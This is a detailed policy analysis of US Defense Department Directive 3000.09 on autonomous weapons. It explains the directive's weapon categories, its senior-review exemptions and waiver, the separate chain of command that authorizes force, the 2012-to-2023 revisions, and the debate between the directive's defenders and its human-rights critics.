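# DoD Directive 3000.09: senior review of autonomous weapons and the question of verified command authorization

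## What the directive governs and who may authorize force

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can carry out part of an attack without a person guiding them. It has two main requirements. The design of every weapon it covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons must also pass senior review, which means that named senior officials must approve them before the department develops them and again before it fields them. Both requirements apply to the weapon itself. A separate, older body of law that is not about autonomy governs who may order anyone to fire it. Public debate about autonomous weapons often confuses the rules for the weapon with the rules for who may order its use.

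### An internal order

A DoD directive is an internal policy document, not a statute or a regulation that binds the public. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's current rules for such documents ("Department of War" has been the department's secondary name since September 2025). Under those rules, a directive establishes policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities among the department's own components. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can approve one, except for some organizational charters. Direction to the public or to other government agencies goes into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. Directive 3000.09 therefore applies to the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It imposes no duty on agencies outside the Pentagon, and it binds weapons manufacturers only through terms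 the department writes into their contracts.

The department can also change the directive without a vote in Congress. Under the same rulebook, the responsible office checks each directive every year against the law and the current administration's policies, and should update or cancel it within ten years. The Secretary can make policy by memorandum too, outside that process. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, the Secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to this directive and explain the reasons for it.

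Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. The department was not trying to hold the technology back. The Federation of American Scientists noted when it reported the release that the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had urged the Pentagon that summer to use autonomy "more aggressively". A minor change followed in 2017, and on 25 January 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a reissue that cancelled the 2012 text. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have the directive reviewed annually.

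The Department of War's 2026 drafting rules could affect any full reissue of the directive, because they limit directives of this type to 12 pages and bar them from including procedures. The 2023 text is 24 pages long and has a whole section on how senior review works. A replacement with similar length and content would seem to need a waiver. Otherwise, the department would have to move the review procedure into an instruction, a lower-ranking document that an under secretary can sign.

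### Which weapons count as autonomous

The 2023 glossary sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is a common example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into its target. Gregory Allen explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that in autonomous mode the Harpy stays aloft for up to nine hours, compares the emissions it detects with an onboard library of enemy radars, and attacks when it finds a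 match. No person selects the specific radar. Ordinary software can do this, and the directive's definition doesn't mention machine learning. A missile that uses very advanced AI to plan its flight path is not autonomous in the directive's sense if a person chose its target.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subclass of autonomous weapon systems. They select and engage targets on their own, but an operator can end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An example is a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it.

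A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense lets such a weapon find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target on its final approach. A familiar example is the fire-and-forget missile. The operator selects a tank and launches, and the missile guides itself to the tank with no further input from the operator.

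A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only selected targets, so the same weapon may fit both definitions. The directive deals with this overlap in its rules on senior review. They count a weapon with both modes as autonomous and allow the semi-autonomous exemption only for a weapon with no mode intended for autonomous use.

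Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones, which the defense company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator has to make the final decision on each target. If so, a drone that could qualify as autonomous is being used as a semi-autonomous one because of choices about its design and operating procedure. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is ambiguous in the opposite way. Its manufacturer says that a human operator performs its precision strikes, but after a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya without a data link to the operator, some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this.

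The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear. An operator need not select each vehicle individually and may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security interprets the glossary's examples as suggesting that a very broad class, such as any armored vehicle, would be too loose. The 2023 text states explicitly that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, "does not constitute a specific target group". It leaves open how long a group remains a group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, the definition does not make clear whether an operator has selected those targets.

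The glossary also defines an unintended engagement, the accident that the directive exists to make less likely, as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. (The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred only to what "human operators" intended.) If a munition launched at an air-defense battery homes in on a civilian airport's radar, that is an unintended engagement. Because the definition depends on what the people using the weapon intended, it does not obviously cover a munition that strikes exactly what a captain aimed it at, on an order the captain had no right to give. One could argue that such an attack was never a "U.S. military operation", but the glossary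 has no separate term for it.

### What the directive covers and leaves out

The directive applies from design through development, testing and fielding to use in combat. It covers force of every kind, lethal or not, kinetic or not, which makes its subject wider than the "lethal autonomous weapons" of diplomatic debate. Seven things fall outside it:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
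- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The last exclusion has probably grown the most in importance since 2012. A program might sift surveillance data and give a targeting staff a ranked list of buildings to strike. If an officer picks a building from the list and a missile flies to it, the missile is semi-autonomous at most, and the unarmed program that shaped the choice arguably lies outside the directive. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. It also says it is unclear where "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions, would fit in the Pentagon's categories. A definition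 based on the individual weapon fits poorly when targets are selected elsewhere in a network.

The directive also covers some weapons that do not need senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of operator-supervised defensive weapons must meet its design and testing standards, but they go through ordinary acquisition channels.

### Two lines of authority

The American military separates building forces from using them, according to a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*, on control and command of the military. The military departments, such as the Department of the Army, organize, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands, such as Central Command, conduct operations with them.

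Senior review applies to building weapons and is tied to two acquisition steps, formal development and fielding. For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department stops maturing a technology and commits to engineering a product. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the same early phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, but a prototype does once a unit has it for real operations, however it was acquired. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an autonomous weapon for some time before reaching the first step that requires review.

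Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Combatant commands*), the chain of command for using forces runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the commander of the combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. Section 164 authorizes that commander to prescribe the chain of command within the command, assign command functions to subordinates, and employ forces as he considers necessary for his assigned missions.

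The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is not in this chain. The President may route communications through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but under the U.S. Code such an assignment "does not confer any command authority". The Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment conduct the senior review that a new autonomous weapon may need. Their offices also give them no place in the chain that orders its use.

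Rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, pass down the same chain. They often reserve certain decisions for a higher commander. Command authorization means permission to use force in a particular operation, passed down from someone entitled to give it.

### One munition, three decisions

A hypothetical American munition much like the Harpy would hunt air-defense radars without an operator choosing among them. People would have to make three decisions about it before it destroyed anything.

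The first is weapon approval. The munition the Army wants selects its own targets and is designed to attack, so it doesn't qualify for the exemptions for defensive systems. Senior officials examine the design, the testing and the legal review, once before formal development and once before fielding. They approve a type of weapon, with certain algorithms, for certain missions, environments and targets. They consider the countermeasures adversaries might take, but not any particular war, and their approval doesn't authorize anyone to attack. The Army could build two thousand of the munitions under that approval and never use one in combat.

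Command authorization comes later, perhaps years after the senior review, and the officials who ran the review have no part in it. The President orders a campaign, the Secretary passes the order on, and the combatant commander issues his own orders to the units below. The rules of engagement permit attacks on air-defense radars inside a defined area but require the commander to decide personally on any attack near a neighboring country's border. A battalion may now use the munition, much as it may use its artillery.

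An officer must then decide whether a particular launch is worth making at that time and place, given what is known about civilian radars nearby. Because the munition is autonomous, human involvement in the decision can end at launch. The officer chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, and the munition selects the specific radar. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator would also have chosen the radar.

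Any of these can be satisfied when another is not. If the battalion launches without a valid order, the attack is unauthorized even if the weapon was properly approved. A presidential order to fight also does not approve a weapon that skipped senior review. The department must either complete the review or get a waiver from the Deputy Secretary on grounds of urgent military need.

Senior review governs only the first decision, but the directive also sets rules for people making the other two. Those who authorize, direct or carry out the use of a covered weapon must act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval. They must also ensure that nobody employs or modifies a weapon to perform an autonomous role for which it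 lacks approval. For example, an officer may not, without new approval, switch a drone approved as semi-autonomous to a mode in which it picks its own targets.

These duties of conduct presuppose a valid order. The directive contains no procedure for an operator, let alone the weapon, to verify that one exists. Its closest provisions call for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" could do. That language fits an intruder who breaks into the controls much better than an officer who has legitimate access to the weapon and exceeds his authority.

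### The "human in the loop" requirement that does not exist

Many people, some senior officers among them, believe that American policy requires a human "in the loop" for every lethal attack. The phrase belongs to a popular shorthand that the Congressional Research Service matches to the directive's categories: in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised ones and out of the loop for full autonomy. The shorthand has no settled standing in law. Nor, as of March 2026, was there an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums, though states reached agreement on the basic elements of one in September, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*

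CSIS collected two examples of the mistake from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that existing policy required the military to keep a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, drew a similar line for lethal effects against people, which he thought was "well within our current policies". Allen replied that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement. Pelini's case is the odder of the two, because defense against drones was among the uses that the directive expressly exempted from senior review.

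The 2023 reissue did not add the requirement. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. It also explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The officer who launched the hypothetical radar-hunting weapon exercised this kind of judgment about the area, the time and the risk to civilians, although no human picked the radar.

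The belief probably persists because programs often behave as if it were true. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review, so keeping an operator in charge of target selection is easier, and outsiders can mistake the easier route for the only lawful one. Just Security leaned slightly toward this view in July 2026, when it suggested that on a natural reading of the directive the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though it conceded that the department had made no direct statement on the matter. The directive cannot show whether any such weapon has been approved, because it sets out how to obtain approval but does not list the weapons that have received it.

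## How senior review works and what changed in 2023

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it fits one of four exemptions. The sponsor (the military department, defense agency or other part of the Pentagon that wants the weapon) must determine whether the weapon is exempt before formal development begins and again before fielding. These rules are in the January 2023 text, which appears to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it in March as the latest version, and the department does not seem to have published the replacement that the White House ordered by September.

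### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive lists the exemptions. The widest covers semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, if they have no autonomous mode.

Another exemption covers the defense of bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on them. An operator must supervise the weapon, which may engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. It must be used for local defense against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to saturate the defenses. The exemption extends to networked defenses, so the gun or launcher doesn't have to be on the base or ship it protects.

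A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that this clause is not limited to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and he wrote this clause-by-clause commentary on the 2023 text for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He is right about the wording, and the result is odd. A supervised gun intended for slow, isolated attacks that a sailor could handle one target at a time is exempt on an uncrewed boat but not on a crewed ship.

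The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that finds enemy radars and jams them on its own would probably qualify, and no operator would have to supervise it.

All four exemptions depend on how the department intends to use the weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt in one role and not in another. The defensive exemptions are restricted to materiel targets, but attacks on those targets can still kill people. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside.

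### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

Scharre writes that under the 2012 directive, a weapon could move through the acquisition system without anyone having to consider whether it needed senior review. The 2023 text requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment to put that question into the department's acquisition guidance. If a sponsor treats a weapon as exempt, there should be a written determination that it is exempt before formal development and another before fielding, whichever acquisition route the program takes. Scharre compares this to creating a box for sponsors to check, and he thinks it will help keep weapons from missing a review they need.

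A sponsor unsure whether a weapon needs senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 text created. Its members represent the three under secretaries involved in senior review, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff: strategy and plans, communications and cyber, force structure, and the Chairman's lawyers. The military departments, which would sponsor many of the weapons, have no seats. The Under Secretary for Policy assigns the chair. The group also advises sponsors on problems the review might raise and later supports the senior officials who conduct it, but it has no vote.

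Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear which person or agency determines when a review is required. The directive's text partly supports this. It requires sponsors to submit any weapon "for which approval is required" and the working group to give advice when a sponsor requests it. It doesn't name an official who makes the determination, and it doesn't give the working group power to examine a weapon unless the sponsor asks. Under the directive alone, a sponsor confident that its weapon is exempt could write the determination itself. The acquisition guidance might name someone else, but the directive doesn't require it to.

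### The officials and what they must verify

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before formal development, as must the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Sponsors send their requests to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

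All three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, so any one of them can stop it. The directive has no procedure for settling a disagreement among them. It requires both reviews if the department develops a weapon and then fields it, which implies that a finished weapon from a foreign manufacturer would need only the fielding review.

Seven conditions apply at each stage. Some of them match and some do not.

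| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the department plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow that judgment and allow lawful, careful use |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon will complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend, or else stop or get more operator input | No separate condition |
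| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate condition |
| Failures | The design addresses them and minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess the weapon under those conditions and show that the department can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior |
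| Training and doctrine | No separate condition | Operators and commanders have them and use them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Operator interface | No separate condition | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and turn functions on and off |
| AI, where the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy | Deployment and use will be consistent with both |
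| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The development review mostly examines a design and a set of plans, while the fielding review mostly examines results. Both use the deliberately flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but only the development review lists limits on time and area as a separate condition. Before fielding, officials would have to rely on the directive's general testing standard to discover that a munition had failed to stay inside its area. Scharre reads the directive as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That is a fair reading of the policy as a whole, though it would have stronger support if the fielding conditions also included these limits.

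The conditions on failure also allow some risk. The 2023 glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It leaves the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. A sponsor could therefore win approval for a munition that sometimes hits the wrong vehicle if the officials consider the error rate acceptable for the mission.

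### The legal review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including one exempt from senior review, needs a separate legal review when the department intends to buy or modify it. The sponsor must make sure the review follows the department's law-of-war directive and its general acquisition directive, and addresses all applicable domestic and international law. For weapons in senior review, the General Counsel's office coordinates on the legal side.

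The approving officials, who do not include the General Counsel, must verify that a legal review "has been completed". Read on its own, this condition doesn't require that the lawyers found the weapon lawful, but under another clause, sponsors may consider supporting only weapons that are consistent with applicable law. An unfavorable legal review ought therefore to lead the sponsor to stop a program before it reaches the under secretaries.

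### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the four approving officials can request a waiver, and any one of them can do so without the agreement of the other three.

The waiver covers Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c of the directive, which together contain both rounds of approval and all the conditions in the table. It doesn't cover the directive's general policy or testing rules. The design of a weapon with a waiver must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, the sponsor must still test it, and the people who use it must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Deputy Secretary can waive senior officials' check that these requirements are met.

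The 2012 directive expressly excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version has no such exclusion, which leaves some doubt about whether a waiver covers legal review. The requirement that officials verify a completed legal review is in Section 4, which the Deputy Secretary can waive. But the sponsor's own duty to have the weapon reviewed is in Section 2, which the waiver doesn't mention, and that duty also refers to separate directives. A waiver therefore probably removes the need for senior officials to confirm the legal review, but not the need for the review itself.

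Section 2 also leaves the effect of a waiver unclear, because it requires combatant commanders to keep weapons out of autonomous roles unless they were approved under paragraph 1.2.c. A strict reading would bar a commander from using a weapon for which the Deputy Secretary had waived approval. The department presumably doesn't read it that way, since the waiver would then be useless for fielding.

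The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require the officials to carry out the missed review once the emergency has passed.

### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 text includes a flow chart that helps sponsors work out whether a weapon needs senior review. It has four questions:

- Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or will the department use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
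- Is it a supervised anti-materiel system that defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it a supervised anti-materiel system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If every answer is no, it goes to senior review, and if it is not approved there, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The chart has no branch for a waiver.

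A destroyer's operator-supervised gun that fires on incoming anti-ship missiles by itself is not semi-autonomous, because nobody selects the individual missiles. But the exemption for defending crewed platforms applies, because a missile is materiel, the ship has a crew and the attack is time-critical. The Navy documents the exemption, completes the legal review and tests the gun, but no under secretary has to approve it. Moving the gun to an uncrewed escort vessel would not change the outcome, because a separate exemption covers the defense of such vessels. Neither exemption would cover a new mode in which the gun searched for and attacked trucks on shore.

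For a missile that a pilot fires at a chosen tank, the answer to the chart's opening question is yes, as long as the missile has no autonomous mode. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, switching on their seekers as they fly toward the target. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The exemption therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile. If a pilot fired it down a road where some enemy tank might be, no operator would have selected the target.

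Losing contact with the operator doesn't in itself make a weapon autonomous. Just Security gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that operators largely piloted by hand until the final dive. It could keep pursuing a selected target after the data link failed, which fits the semi-autonomous definition because the operator had already made the selection.

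The third weapon is a loitering munition that searches a square of farmland for 40 minutes and attacks any armored vehicle its software recognizes. An officer chooses the square and the type of target, but no particular vehicle. Armored vehicles in general are a class of targets and not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It isn't defending anything, and its force is lethal. Every answer on the chart is no. (Such weapons may already exist elsewhere. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.)

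Before formal development, the munition's sponsor would have to show the three officials how the design keeps attacks inside the square and within the 40 minutes. It would also have to explain how the software and the choice of area reduce the risk to tractors, ambulances and the people near them. Before fielding, the officials would expect test results under realistic conditions, probably with decoys and jamming, and evidence that trained operators understand what the munition can and cannot recognize. If the munition uses AI, both reviews would also cover the AI principles.

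### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Suppose the officials approved the munition for use against armored vehicles in open country, and the Army has fielded it. A later version must go through both stages of review again if it falls outside the scope of that approval. It does so if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, target sets, or the countermeasures the department expects from an adversary "substantially differ" from those originally approved. Scharre calls this rule a particularly consequential addition.

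If the Army also wants the munition to attack fuel trucks, the target set has changed. Military fuel trucks can look much like civilian ones, so the risk to non-targets differs from the one the officials considered, and a new review is almost certainly due. A new review would also almost certainly be due if the Army wanted the munition to target people.

Changes to the algorithm are harder to judge. Engineers might retrain the recognition software so that it stops mistaking combine harvesters for tanks, which changes the algorithm but not the munition's job. To field a weapon, the department must be able to reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior, and that requirement would make little sense if every correction had to go back through six approvals. A fix like this probably needs new testing but not a new senior review. If the engineers instead installed software that let 50 munitions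 divide up targets among themselves, the earlier tests would be little help in predicting how the group behaved, and the case for a new review would be strong.

The directive doesn't specify where the threshold lies between these examples or name an official to decide whether a difference is substantial, although a sponsor can ask the working group. A lot will depend on how the officials worded the original approval. An approval for "ground vehicles" would allow many later changes that one for "armored vehicles in open country" would not.

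An enemy might also start using better decoys against an unchanged munition. Expected countermeasures are on the list, but the rule covers modified versions of approved weapons, so a change on the enemy's side alone probably would not trigger a review. The directive deals with that situation mainly through monitoring after fielding, which should show when a weapon needs more testing.

The recognition software might run on a server elsewhere in the network, rather than on the munition, and send the munition the location of a vehicle to hit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which followed the June 2026 presidential memorandum, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require an updated definition. Under the current text, a sponsor could argue that updating the server doesn't modify the weapon.

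Under a separate rule, an older weapon that never went through senior review needs the full review if a sponsor modifies it into an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. The Air Force could not, for example, avoid the process by adding target-selection software to a cruise missile it already owns.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department's own news story reposted by ASDNews, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Scharre agrees that the essence of the review process is largely the same, but he marks many clauses as new, and a few of them change which weapons need review. The comparison below uses the 2012 text with its minor 2017 amendments.

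| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Under Secretary for Policy and Vice Chairman at both stages, with a different third official at each | Mostly reorganization |
| Weapons with an autonomous mode | No explicit rule | Need review unless another exemption applies | Clarified |
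| Defense of crewed sites and platforms | Exempt if supervised | Exempt if supervised, including networked defense | Expanded |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if supervised | New |
| Human targets | Exempt defensive weapons may not select people | Exempt defensive weapons may select only materiel | Reworded |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Expanded |
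| Risks to non-targets | No separate condition | Condition for development approval | New |
| AI ethical principles | Absent | Apply to AI in all covered weapons and at both review stages | New |
| Changes to approved weapons | No explicit rule on repeat review | Substantial differences require a new review | New |
| Record of an exemption | No requirement | Written determination before each stage | New |
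| Working group | None | Advises sponsors and supports reviewers | New |
| Waiver | Legal review excluded | No stated exclusion | Loosened |
| "Formal development", "fielding" and "specific target group" | No definitions | Defined | Clarified |

The change of approving officials is smaller than it looks. In 2018 the department split the office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics in two, and the 2023 text gives one review stage to each successor. The move from the Chairman to the Vice Chairman is a small step down in rank. (Scharre's note on the approvals lists the Vice Chairman as a 2012 approver, but the 2012 text names the Chairman.) The 2023 text also changes "and" to "or" in the list of approvers who can request a waiver, which Scharre takes to mean that they no longer all have to agree.

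Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive bans autonomous weapons that target people, although the wording can mislead. The 2012 version let exempt defensive weapons select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 version lets them select only materiel targets. Scharre considers the substance the same, and for practical purposes he seems to be right. A weapon that targets people has to go through senior review, where officials apply the same conditions as for a weapon that targets tanks.

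The exemptions for networked defense and for uncrewed vessels matter more. Scharre explains that the 2012 rules kept people near an exempt weapon, so that someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. He gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's air-defense system. The department no longer needs senior approval to put a supervised Aegis on an uncrewed ship. The operator must still be able to intervene, but possibly only over a communications link.

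Some of the language on testing also became weaker. The 2012 directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 directive requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new phrase is arguably more realistic, because no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy. But the department also added testing duties. The rules now apply whatever acquisition route a program takes, and monitoring must continue after fielding.

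The AI ethical principles date from 2020, after the 2012 directive. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most concrete of these for a weapon, because it requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The 2023 directive makes consistency with the principles a condition of approval, which gives them a firmer place than the six responsible AI tenets that grew out of them. Those tenets are in a 2021 memo and not in a department instruction, as a Government Accountability Office official pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

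Much of the rest of the 2023 text makes the old process easier to follow. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flow chart and the working group had turned a vague review into a procedure that a program could complete, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. The directive also still excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

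The 2023 text dropped a rule that bears on who may direct a weapon. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operators, they could engage only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". The rule's practical effect may survive, because a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But dropping the rule also removed its requirement that the operator be "authorized". The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires only that "an operator" select the target, and the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

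## Two readings of the directive: a demanding safeguard or a route to approval

The Defense Department made senior review easier to follow in 2023, which intensified an older disagreement about the review's purpose. Defenders of the directive see the review as a check that no other kind of weapon has to pass, while critics see it as a procedure for getting autonomous weapons approved. The two sides largely agree on what the directive permits.

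The directive's defenders know it from working in the Pentagon. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and Michael Horowitz ran the office that rewrote it, so both are defending their own work. Gregory Allen has also worked in the department, though he led neither effort. All three understand how weapons programs operate.

The critics are outsiders, and they are not fully independent of one another. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 critique, published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, credits several points to an email from Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who also wrote his own article on the revision.

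### The case for a hurdle rather than a ban

Senior review adds to the testing and legal review that all American weapons go through. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, counted 11 additional requirements in the 2012 text. A sponsor had to present considerable evidence on each before the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries would sign. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a public interview with Horowitz, Allen said the name "senior review" almost undersold an "astonishingly senior" process. The officials' rank is part of the safeguard. If an approved munition later attacks a bus, the department knows which three people accepted the test results, and they can't easily claim that a program office didn't tell them.

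Horowitz argues that the department wants these checks out of self-interest. A commander has no use for an unpredictable weapon, and the troops who fire it may die if it fails. Commanders and operators are therefore "strongly incentivized to get it right", as he told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a podcast interview from March 2026. The directive sets specific requirements that serve this interest, such as tests against an enemy who jams and deceives. Scharre adds that the department can't do this testing without qualified people, so he welcomes the 2023 provisions on training and certifying testers.

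The argument from self-interest is stronger for failures that endanger American forces or waste munitions than for harm to bystanders. A commander who is losing a battle might accept a munition that destroys every tank it encounters but occasionally destroys a tractor too. The 2023 text has a separate condition on risks to non-targets, which Scharre calls an important addition because much of the concern about these weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

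To explain why autonomous weapons should not simply be banned, Horowitz begins with weapons already in service. The Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, since 1980. Sailors normally control it, but when too many missiles arrive at once, an operator can switch on a mode in which the gun engages them by itself. A radar-hunting missile of the same era turns on its seeker after launch, and nobody can call it back if the radar it finds is on the roof of a school. A ban on every attack without continuous human control would prohibit both weapons, but anyone drafting a ban that exempted them would have to explain why a better seeker makes a weapon unacceptable.

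The war in Ukraine has made the boundary harder to draw. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometer. Allen said in the 2024 interview that once the link is lost, a remotely piloted weapon is either useless or autonomous.

Horowitz (2025) would rather judge each weapon against its mission. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he writes that it is easier to imagine proving that software can recognize enemy ships or aircraft than proving that it can tell whether a particular person is a lawful target. He expects an autonomous tank to be among the hardest weapons to test, because it could meet so many different situations. To be ready, he argues, a new weapon should be at least as good as the ones already in use.

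He also doubts that diplomats can keep up. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes his February 2026 warning that multilateral negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". An internal directive is quicker to change, especially now that this one is due for review every year. But the department can loosen the rules just as quickly, which a treaty or a statute would make harder.

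### What the critics want instead

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want a treaty and American law to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The same rules would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody can use them without meaningful human control. Until these rules are adopted, the two organizations ask the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

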